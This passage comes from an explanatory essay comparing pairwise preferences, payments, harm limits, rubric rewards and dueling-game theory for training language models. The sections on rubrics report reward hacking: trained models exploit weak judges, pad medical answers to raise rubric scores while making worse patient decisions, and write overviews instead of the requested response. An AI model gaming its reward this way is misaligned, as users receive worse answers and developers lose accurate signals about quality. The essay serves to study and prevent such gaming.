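y′ is the preferred response, y is the other one, π_ref is the reference model, and w is the stated payment. The first two terms give the gap between the scores that the trained model implicitly assigns to the two responses, and the loss is smallest when this gap equals w. At the start of training every gap is 0, so DPO's update gives every pair equal weight, while CDPO's weights each pair in proportion to w. An improvement worth 100 therefore gets 500 times the weight of one worth 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that fitting a reward model to payments in this way always leads to the developer's favorite feasible model, given enough data to cover every prompt and pair of responses.

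To test the idea, they hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labeling experience. The labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They reported that stating a payment took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. In the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, one high payment (6.34) was for replacing a bare spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and a low one (0.13) was for a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family.

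On held-out pairs, a model trained with CDPO on the payments predicted them with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained with DPO on the choices, so the payments aren't just noise. However, CDPO trains a model to minimize this error and DPO doesn't, so CDPO should have some advantage, and the result can't show that people pay more for what helps them more.

A small experiment comes closest to testing the theorem's claim. Labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 judgments, CDPO, which uses the payments, favored the preferred model (or one tied with it) 90.3% of the time, while DPO, which counts wins, did so 83.3% of the time. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases (12%), where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

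Whitfill and Slocum also simulated raters with a reward model that supplied the exact reward gaps between responses. CDPO raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did, and it performed better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. They infer that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if they cost ten times as much. That inference holds only if the labels are as accurate as the simulated ones, and real payments are less accurate.

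With the real payments, the gains were smaller and depended on how much each pair counted:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, pairs weighted by importance (judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
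| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the argument implies, CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but it is more accurate on the pairs that matter more and less accurate on style. However, most of the percentages are close to chance, and they vary greatly with the penalty strength β. With a β of 0.01, CDPO favored the preferred response in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%. With a β of 0.25, both did so in only 34%. The payments seem to have helped even by the ordinal standard, since Arena-Hard counts wins, but the gain there is only about two percentage points.

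### Strength labels in larger systems

Developers had already used simpler measures of strength. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers asked raters how much better the chosen response was and trained the reward model to leave a wider margin between the scores when the preference was stronger. This improved its accuracy on helpfulness, especially for responses that were easy to tell apart. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they dropped the margin because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Wang and colleagues also found that adding a margin did not change their reward model's overall RewardBench score. In *ResponseRank* (2025), using stated strength added 0.6 points on the same benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

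*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) had more success. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry form but sets each pair's target win rate according to the gap in quality. In the paper's illustration, a response nine points better should win about 95% of the time and one three points better about 70%, whereas ordinary training aims for 100% for both. The gaps came from GPT-4's ratings or from votes on Reddit replies. With the Reddit data, ordinary DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.84 to 6.49 out of 10, while margin matching raised it to 7.23. With GPT-4's ratings, the two methods finished only 0.13 points apart.

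The weak results are evidence against the idea that strength labels make a reward model much better at picking winners. They are weaker evidence about trade-offs, because RewardBench gives one point for each correct pair within a category, however much better the preferred response is. The labels are also crude. Treating "much better" as three times "slightly better" is a guess, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes learning the boundaries between such labels together with the scores.

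### Comparing answers to different questions

Raters could also compare responses across prompts, which requires no numbers. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed raters two requests, each with one response, and asked which response better answered its own request. In one case, one user asked why a dog was scratching and another asked for chili recipes. Each response had already lost to another answer to its own request. The rater preferred the one about the dog because it offered an answer and the other didn't.

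When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, raters (humans and ChatGPT, with their results averaged) preferred one of them in 71% of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, raters preferred the earlier loser 19% of the time and rated the two equal 28% of the time. Winning one comparison was therefore a poor guide to how well a response served its user.

Bansal and colleagues then trained a model on ordinary and cross-prompt comparisons together. Its win rate against reference answers was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on open-ended requests. Part of this gain could have come from training on twice as many comparisons, but on summaries the advantage was still 4.2 points when both models were trained on the same number. ChatGPT both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned ChatGPT's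 preferences.

Cross-prompt comparison might even produce cleaner labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than two responses to the same prompt, so raters should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In the experiments in *Reviving The Classics* (2025), reward models usually learned more efficiently from cross-prompt pairs. But Bansal and colleagues found that human raters agreed on 69% of ordinary comparisons between summaries and only 62% of those across prompts. The proof assumes that people judge a gap of a given size equally well in both settings, and comparing summaries of two different posts may be harder.

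For the spreadsheet and painkiller prompts, this kind of comparison recovers information that ordinary pairs lose. Subtracting 17 from both spreadsheet scores doesn't change any prediction about ordinary pairs, but it lowers the worse spreadsheet answer from 8 to −9, just below the lower of the two dangerous doses (−8). Raters would almost always say that the spreadsheet answer serves its user better than that dose does, so their judgments would count against the shifted scores.

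Comparisons across prompts also give some information about the size of an improvement. If the accurate medical answer ranks above both versions of a letter, and the dangerous one ranks below both, correcting the medical answer must be worth more than polishing the letter. But the ranking can't show whether it is worth more than polishing two letters, or five hundred. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure strength of preference, and that some pairs, such as a reply about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbor's wifi, are hard to compare.

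### Whose money, and measured from where

Payments do measure strength of preference, but the payments in CardinalPrefs were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists usually find stated and real payments to be fairly similar. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence that hypothetical payments for language models follow people's other judgments. In that study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four models, then rated each one and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The average payments put the models in the same order as the ratings, and the two measures agreed on a person's favorite 72.3% of the time. However, these bids were for whole models after a conversation, and people are much less used to putting a price on one slightly clearer paragraph. The models that drew the highest bids were also more flattering than the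 untuned one, so willingness to pay can have the same faults as ordinary preference.

Five labelers are also very few. Only one of them priced each training example, so nothing averages out a careless or eccentric figure, and agreement was only about 67% on a small set that several people judged. Money matters less to people who have plenty of it, so one labeler might pay $10 for an improvement and another $1 for the same one. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which assumes that all labelers saw equally important prompts and care equally about them. If one labeler happened to see only small differences in style, dividing by that labeler's small standard deviation would make those differences look as important as the medical errors another labeler saw. The labelers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and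 would not have taken the painkiller themselves.

Language models would be a cheap replacement for them, but may not give usable prices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $8 for one item and $5 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $3 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested for this consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers.

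Better labelers and real money could reduce these problems, but they would not establish a zero point for worth. A payment to exchange one response for another measures only the difference in worth between them. A rater who pays according to worth would state the same price for the clearer spreadsheet answer as for the lower painkiller dose. Whitfill and Slocum themselves prove more generally that preferences among models determine the worth of responses only up to a common scale and a separate constant for each prompt.

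Their theorem still holds despite this, because each prompt's constant adds the same amount to every feasible model's total. But payments alone can't show whether the best feasible model is safe to release. Offering a refusal as a third response would help in the painkiller example, since raters would pay 8 to replace the lower dose with the refusal. Without that option, both doses could be dangerous even if we knew exactly how much raters would pay to get the lower dose instead of the higher one.

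## The case for a standard that each response must meet

Supporters of a floor, a minimum standard that a response must meet however it compares with the alternative, want training to determine whether each response is fit to send. If two responses recommend different painkiller doses, for example, both could be unfit, even if one is better than the other. Supporters hold that some qualities are essential, and that clarity or detail can't make up for their absence. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives the example of a financial model with the wrong discount rate, which does damage however good the accompanying text is. The benchmark gives a response zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. A response that passes them all starts at 0.40 and can gain up to 0.60 more for other qualities.

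### Putting a price on harm

A floor requires two separate judgments of a response: how well it answers the request, here called its helpfulness, and whether it is harmful. The training goal is then

maximize the average helpfulness of π, subject to P(π gives a harmful response) ≤ δ

where δ is a limit that the developer chooses, such as 1%. Training algorithms can't easily obey a limit directly, so they turn it into a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and maximize

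average helpfulness − λ × (P(harmful response) − δ)

The policy changes to raise this total. Meanwhile, λ rises when harmful responses exceed the limit and falls when they stay under it, but never below 0.

Suppose spreadsheet and painkiller prompts are equally common. Raters who set harm aside give the two spreadsheet answers 9 and 8, the lower dose 6, the higher dose 5, and the refusal 0 because it leaves the question unanswered. They separately mark both doses as harmful. Naming the lower dose scores 6 points more than refusing but incurs a penalty of λ. While λ is below 6, the best policy always names the lower dose, so half of its responses are harmful and λ keeps rising. The best policy always refuses when λ is above 6. When λ is exactly 6, the two options tie, and the policy meets a 1% limit on harmful responses if it names a dose on no more than 2% of painkiller prompts. The spreadsheet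 user gets the clearer explanation whatever the value of λ, since neither answer to that prompt is harmful.

The two prompts had identical pair labels, but the harm labels now distinguish them. Helpfulness still needs no zero point, because λ is weighed only against the 6-point gap. If the policy could choose only between the two doses, it could not meet the limit and λ would grow without bound, which would at least alert the developer. The constant-sum game would return the lower dose without warning.

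A limit on how often a policy fails is much weaker than a standard that every response must meet. Under a 1% limit, a model that answers a million questions a day can give 10,000 harmful answers a day, and the limit doesn't control who receives them. If one prompt in a hundred were about painkillers, the policy could name a dangerous dose in every answer about them and still meet the limit. Only a limit of zero (δ = 0) protects each user, and λ must then exceed the largest gain in helpfulness that any harmful response offers.

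### Safe RLHF and the average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early version of this idea, began with a minimum standard for each response but ended with a weaker one. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness, but only the full answer is labeled harmful.

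Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They also trained a cost model C, which estimates how harmful a response is, by minimizing

−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s × C(y)) − log σ(s′ × C(y′))

Here y is the response that the workers ranked as more harmful, σ is the logistic function, and s and s′ are the labels of the two responses, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of safe responses below 0, as if the workers had compared each response with an imaginary one whose cost is 0. If the model gives the two painkiller doses costs of 9 and 8, lowering both by 17 leaves the first term unchanged but raises the sum of the other two by about 17. The labels therefore set the zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine. The rankings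 still mattered, since using a plain safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less.

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as C ≤ 0 for every response. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they instead limited the average of C, and adjusted the weight λ as a running average of C moved above or below the limit. Three rounds of training on the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca cut harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. None of the seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. But from the second round on, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so the improvement over the three rounds isn't all due to the adjustable weight.

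An average lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives a safe response with cost −10 to one prompt and an unsafe response with cost 5 to another. The average is −2.5, so the model passes. With those two costs, it could give the unsafe response two-thirds of the time and still average 0.

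They propose replacing the cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. They tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost made the model no safer, while training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses.

An average can also hide rare disasters. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's whole distribution of harm scores, from the safest responses to the most harmful, with that of a reference policy. In tests on unfamiliar prompts, its models were more often harmless than ones trained with Safe RLHF. This standard is again relative, because a policy can improve on a dangerous reference and remain dangerous. The training constraint also adds up the parts of the distribution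 where the new policy is less harmful than the reference, without subtracting the parts where it is more harmful. A large improvement on ordinary responses could therefore offset a worse extreme, unless the developer gives the extreme more weight.

Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. All these methods still depend on the cost model. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about one response in seven, so a limit on C only approximately limits harm.

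### Learning from one response at a time

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, does without the second response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a model on single responses that carry the label desirable or undesirable. They borrow from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for each response is

- w_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the response is desirable
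- w_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if it is undesirable

where r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] measures how much more likely the response has become than it was under the reference model, w_D and w_U are fixed weights, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and z₀ is the reference point.

If raters mark both painkiller doses undesirable, KTO makes both less likely and leaves more probability for other responses, including a refusal. If they mark both spreadsheet answers desirable, KTO favors both. DPO would instead raise one response relative to the other in each pair. A drawback of KTO is that it doesn't learn which spreadsheet explanation is clearer.

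Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to a prompt's scores changes these values if z₀ stays fixed, even though it doesn't change any prediction about pairs. With z₀ at 0 and β at 0.1, σ converts the worths of the spreadsheet answers to 0.71 and 0.69, and those of the painkiller doses to 0.31 and 0.29.

In KTO, however, z₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, not the point where harm begins. This divergence equals the average of r over the current model's own responses, so a response counts as a gain or loss relative to that average. Sampling those responses would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging r over the mismatched pairs. They replace a negative average with 0 and use the same value for every example in the batch.

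This makes KTO only partly relative. The label alone determines whether training makes a response more or less likely, and z₀ affects by how much. Removing z₀ lowered one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5.

The source of the labels matters more. In most of the experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took preference pairs and marked every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive. Under that rule, the lower of the two dangerous doses would count as desirable. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and it still beat DPO when trained on only one response to each prompt. These results show that single labels are enough to train a good model, but not what a real standard would add, because the labels recorded only the outcomes of comparisons.

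D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe how treating winners as good can backfire. If winning responses rate about 8 out of 10 and the model already produces responses that rate 9, making the winners more likely can make the model worse. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, models weaker than the one they were training wrote about 80% of the winners. Their method lets the developer choose between making the winner more likely and the loser less likely, or reducing the probability of both but the loser's more. To choose, the developer must know how good the winners are, but only relative to the model's own responses. Researchers have kept using labels on individual responses for other purposes. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

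### Checklists as rewards

Most recent work on explicit standards uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A second model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

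One rubric-based training method gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed mistake 0.9. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version of this method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a judge's single 1-to-10 rating. In that version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the gain came from having written criteria rather than from adding up points.

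A weighted sum doesn't enforce a minimum standard, because a response can fail an essential criterion and still outscore one that meets it. Suppose a rubric for the painkiller prompt has one essential criterion worth 1.0 point (the dose is safe), two important ones worth 0.7 each (the interval between doses and a warning about alcohol) and two optional ones worth 0.3 each (plain language and an offer to answer more questions). An answer that recommends a dangerous dose but meets every other criterion earns 2.0 of 3.0 points, or 0.67. One that gives only the safe dose, in a plain sentence, earns 1.3 points, or 0.43.

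*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of compensation in practice. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on summed medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria about whether the response made the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for that case. The incentive was present before training. Editing the untrained model's answers to name one more medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

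The researchers then sorted the same criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. That recovered about a third of the lost score. Their full method also gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. It reached 36.8 on the decision criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones. The untrained model scored much higher on the decision criteria, at 54.1, though partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the detailed requirements. A high score in one group can also still make up for a low score in another. A language model scored the answers in all of these tests, so clinicians might judge them differently.

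Other recent designs give no reward to a response that falls below a minimum standard. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) does the same if a response breaks any of its rules against gaming the rubric. Under a rule of this kind, the dangerous painkiller answer would score 0 and the safe one-sentence answer would still score 0.43.

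A strict rubric can turn into a comparison during training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a response as acceptable only if it satisfies every item. But the method averages the item scores, labels the higher-scoring of two responses as preferred, and trains on the pair with DPO. It was the only method tested that improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, so the checklist produced better pairs. When both responses fail an item, however, the preference label doesn't record that neither was acceptable.

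The same thing happens less visibly in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for rubric training. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, this division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 then have the same effect as rewards of 0.2 and 0.1.

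A gate is still useful under GRPO. If the responses giving the two doses both score 0, neither is above the average, so the model learns nothing from them, whereas a comparison would reinforce the one with the lower dose. If one response in a larger group passes the gate, training makes that response more likely. As in self-play, the model must produce an acceptable response before training can favor it.

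### How models game a rubric

How strict a rubric is in practice depends on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models recheck its verdicts. Of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

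The most common error, in about a third of cases, was passing a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. This is a particular problem for floors, which require several conditions to hold together. The grouped rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* use one verdict for a whole set of criteria, which may lead to the same mistake. Checking each criterion separately and combining the verdicts by a fixed rule would avoid some of these errors, but a single criterion can also contain two requirements.

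Better judges don't help with faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Even when a model was trained with the better judge, model judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Developers can add criteria for such faults once they notice them, but a standard can't exclude a harm that no one has thought to list. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

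### Who draws the line, and what happens on either side of it

Someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and people disagree. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another 66.53% of the time on safety, 69.00% on helpfulness, and 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. Separating the questions therefore seems to have made judging easier, though safety remained contentious. Written criteria also help. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave language models a detailed description of each grade, the models' grades matched human grades more closely. Macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts every grade equally and has a maximum of 100, rose by 4.3 points on average when the models graded single responses, and by about 1 point when they saw two responses together.

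Better agreement about whether responses meet a standard doesn't make the standard legitimate. The 14 categories of harm were fixed before the crowdworkers began, and language models write many of the newer rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones on HealthBench if the model had seen a reference answer (35.9% against 34.8%) and less well if it hadn't (32.0%). These scores measure how useful the rubrics are for training, not whose standards they should contain. The limit δ is also a choice. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical service might tolerate almost no harmful responses while a general assistant could accept more. Approval voting lets each voter decide which options are acceptable, so voters may still apply different standards.

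A hard threshold also scores mild and severe failures the same. If every dangerous dose scores zero, training doesn't reward a model for moving from ten times the safe maximum to just above it. Grouped criteria slow learning in a similar way. In a group of four, if the model meets each of the other three half the time, improving on the fourth earns only an eighth of the group's weight. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity. The company reports that this made the remaining failures less severe, and that the models also became more helpful.

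But with a graded penalty, a sufficiently helpful response can again outweigh the penalty. Peng and colleagues' method partly avoids this. It trains safe responses only for helpfulness. For unsafe ones, it weighs helpfulness against a penalty that comes to dominate as λ grows. A response that recommends a slightly excessive dose then receives a smaller penalty than one that recommends an extreme dose, but good writing can't make up for either penalty.

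A threshold doesn't distinguish an adequate response from an excellent one if both pass. *RuACT* (2026) addresses this by finding criteria that every sampled response meets and splitting each into as many as three finer ones. It keeps a finer criterion only if some responses pass it and others fail. Safe RLHF doesn't need this fix because it learned helpfulness from comparisons. Once both spreadsheet answers have passed, the simplest way to choose between them is still to ask a rater which explanation is clearer.

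## Whether beating a rival also serves the user

Comparisons alone are not enough, because the policy that wins most often can differ from the one that helps users most. Suppose policy X gives every user a response worth 6, while policy Y gives a response worth 7 with probability 0.6 and a harmful one worth −50 otherwise. If raters always choose the response worth more, Y wins 60% of its comparisons with X. But the average worth of Y's responses is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−50) = −15.8, so on average its users would be better off with no response.

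Y's good response leads by only one point, so rater error matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that response would win 73% of the time instead of always, which lowers Y's overall win rate to 44%. But the problem remains if Y's good response is worth 9, because Y then wins 57% of comparisons even with these errors, and its average worth is still −14.6.

The conflict arises because Y can't give its good response without also giving its bad one. A policy that always gave the response worth 7 would beat both X and Y and have the highest average. Munos and colleagues' example, in which the policy with the higher average score narrowly loses, depends on a similar restriction. They note that a strong KL penalty can have almost the same effect, because it keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's. Similarly, a model that can't distinguish its bold, correct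 answers from its bold, dangerous ones can't give the first kind without also giving the second.

Competition can reward risk even when every strategy has the same average. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani et al., 2016) studies the General Lotto game, in which each player chooses a probability distribution over non-negative numbers with a fixed average and then draws a number from it. In the usual version, the higher number wins. If the average must be 6, a player who always draws 6 loses six times in seven to one who draws 7 with probability 6/7 and 0 otherwise.

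A player who wants to avoid losing does best to spread offers evenly between 0 and 12. An opponent who offers z beats this strategy with probability at most z/12, and since the opponent's offers average 6, the opponent wins at most half the time. The player's own offers also average 6, but a quarter of them are below 3. If 3 were the minimum for a safe response, a player who always offered 6 would meet it every time, while the player who spread offers evenly would fail one user in four.

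### Search engines in a duel

Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Dueling algorithms*, show how to turn any optimization problem with an uncertain element into a contest. In the ordinary problem, one player chooses an option x to minimize its average cost c(x, ω), where ω is something the player can't know in advance, such as which web page a user wants. In the duel, two players choose options x and x′, chance then settles ω, and the player with the lower cost wins. The first player's payoff is

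P(c(x, ω) < c(x′, ω)) + ½ × P(c(x, ω) = c(x′, ω))

This game is constant-sum because the other player receives the rest of the point. Munos and colleagues describe a preference model of the same form, in which a randomly chosen person scores both responses and prefers the higher-scoring one. For a language model, ω could be the person who wrote the prompt, because people who type the same words may need different answers.

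The main example is a contest between two search engines. A user wants one page, and each engine has only the probability that each page is the right one. The user chooses the engine that ranks the right page higher. *Price of Competition and Dueling Games* (Dehghani, HajiAghayi and colleagues, 2016) gives a case with three pages, whose probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Listing them in that order is best for the user, who finds the right page at position 0.35 × 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.97 on average.

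A rival can move the first page to the bottom and the other two up one place. The rival then wins whenever the user wants either of those two, which is 65% of the time. But the average position of the page the user wants gets worse, rising to 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 2.02. The first page drops two places while the others rise only one each, and the win rate reflects how often each change matters to the user but not its size.

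Immorlica and colleagues asked how often the standard solutions to five problems lose to an opponent who knows those solutions. They define a method's beatability as the share of duels it loses in the worst case.

| Problem | Standard method | Share of duels an opponent can win |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking n pages | List the likeliest first | 1 − 1/n |
| Racing along uncertain roads | Take the route with the shortest average time | 100% |
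| Hiring from a pool that both employers interview | Pass over the first 37% of candidates, then take the first who beats them all | Between 51% and 82% |
| Compressing data | Huffman coding, which gives common items short codes | Between 67% and 75% |
| Searching a sorted list | Check the middle item, then repeat in the half that remains | 62.5% |

In the race, a route that always takes 30 minutes would lose 99% of the time to one that takes 29 minutes on 99 days out of 100 and ten hours on the remaining day. The second route averages almost 35 minutes, so a traveler who needs to arrive should take the first. In the compression duel, an opponent can win about two-thirds of the time by giving one of the most common items the longest code, which shortens the code of nearly every other item by one step.

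In some problems, serving the user doesn't conflict with beating a rival. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if every item's probability is a power of one half (such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8), Huffman coding can't lose more than half its duels. The hiring rule is also much harder to beat than the ranking rule, partly because it finds the best candidate 37% of the time, and in those cases an opponent can at best tie.

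### The price of competition

Beatability shows whether a player has a reason to abandon a method, but not how much the user loses as a result. In the search example, the list that wins 65% of duels makes the average position only 0.05 worse. Immorlica and colleagues left open whether competition makes results better or worse overall, and Dehghani and colleagues took up the question. They define the price of competition as

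(value to the user of the worst unbeatable strategy) / (value to the user of the best possible strategy)

An unbeatable strategy, like a Nash policy, wins at least half its duels on average against every opponent. Despite the measure's name, a higher figure is better, and 1 means the user loses nothing from competition. The measure counts only the user's value because the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, however good or bad the results are.

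In the three-page example, the list that beats the original loses 67% of the time to a third list, which loses 68% of the time to the original, so an unbeatable engine has to randomize. It must put the most likely page first 36.6% of the time, second 26.8% and last 36.6%. Every page then has an average position of 2, so the user finds the right one at position 2.00 on average, compared with 1.97 for the best list. If a page in first, second or third place is worth 2, 1 or 0, the best list has an average value of 1.03 and the unbeatable strategy 1.00, so competition preserves 97% of the value.

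Dehghani and colleagues prove that the ranking duel never does very badly by this measure. If value falls by the same amount with each step down the list, an unbeatable strategy preserves at least 61.2% of the best possible value when there are ten or more pages. They also show that the guarantee can't exceed 83.3%. The guarantee holds because if an engine puts a very likely page below an unlikely one too often, an opponent can swap the two and win. If one page is ten times as likely as another, an unbeatable strategy must rank it higher at least 80% of the time. An engine gives up many wins when it loses on a page that many users want, so its interests stay fairly close to the user's.

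For other ways of valuing positions, the guarantee for rankings falls to 25%, and the search and compression duels have no fixed percentage that always holds. The bad cases involve values that change sharply at a threshold. Suppose two players each build a decision tree that leads to four equally likely files. A balanced tree reaches every file in two steps, while a lopsided tree reaches them in one, two, three and three steps. The balanced tree wins on two files, ties on one and loses on one, and no other tree beats it. But suppose a file is worth 1 to the user if found in one step, 0.01 if found in two and nothing if found in three. The lopsided tree is then worth 0.2525 on average and the balanced one 0.01, so competition preserves 4% of the value. Reducing the 0.01 brings that share as close to zero as we like.

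The search duel fails in a similar way. Suppose users want the first of 24 items in a sorted list 20% of the time, the other 23 are equally likely, and almost all the value comes from finding the item on the first check. Checking the popular item first would serve users best. But all the other items are then on one side, and many take longer to find, so an opponent can win by starting elsewhere. An unbeatable strategy can satisfy users on the first check only 3.5% of the time.

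Dehghani and colleagues prove that thresholds are always the hardest case. Any non-negative value can be split into thin layers, each of which counts only if the value reaches a certain level. A value of 3, for example, reaches every level up to 3 and none above it. The players' behavior depends only on which result is better, so the same strategies remain unbeatable if we change the results' values but keep their order. So if competition preserves at least a quarter of the value in every layer, it preserves at least a quarter of the total.

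Many answers are valuable only if they meet some basic requirement. A program may be useful only if it runs, and a painkiller dose is acceptable only if it is safe. A player who wins by being slightly better on most requests has no particular reason to meet such a requirement.

The guarantees also require that no result be worth less than zero, which is a serious limitation when responses can be harmful. If we subtract 1 from the value of each position in the three-page example, first place is worth 1, second 0 and third −1. The game and both strategies stay the same, but the best list is now worth 0.03 and the unbeatable strategy 0. Competition preserves 97% of the value on the first scale and none of it on the second. We can't determine from the comparison data which scale is right.

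A user who can see both players' results may do better than these figures suggest. Immorlica and colleagues point out that such a user could take the higher of the two positions. With the original list and the one that beats it, the right page would be at position 1.32 on average, because each list ranks the other's weak page higher. Dehghani and colleagues instead assume that the user settles on one player, which fits most uses of language models better, since people usually receive a single response.

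### What economists know about paying by rank

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models existed, because firms often reward workers for beating each other. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). In their basic model, two workers choose how hard to work, luck adds to or subtracts from what each produces, and the firm pays a larger prize to whoever produces more. A worker keeps adding effort until

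(winner's prize − loser's prize) × (increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of effort) = cost of that unit to the worker

Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes. If a unit of output is worth $10 to the firm and an extra unit raises a worker's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, a $500 gap gives the worker the right incentive. Lazear and Rosen show that such a contest can be as efficient as paying for each unit produced, if the workers don't mind risk.

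Relative pay has an advantage when the same luck affects everyone. In a recession, two salespeople may both sell far less than usual through no fault of their own. Paying each for total sales would punish them both, while comparing their sales cancels out the recession's effect and leaves mostly the difference in their work. Similarly, if a strict rater takes two points off every response, comparing two responses scored by that rater removes the deduction.

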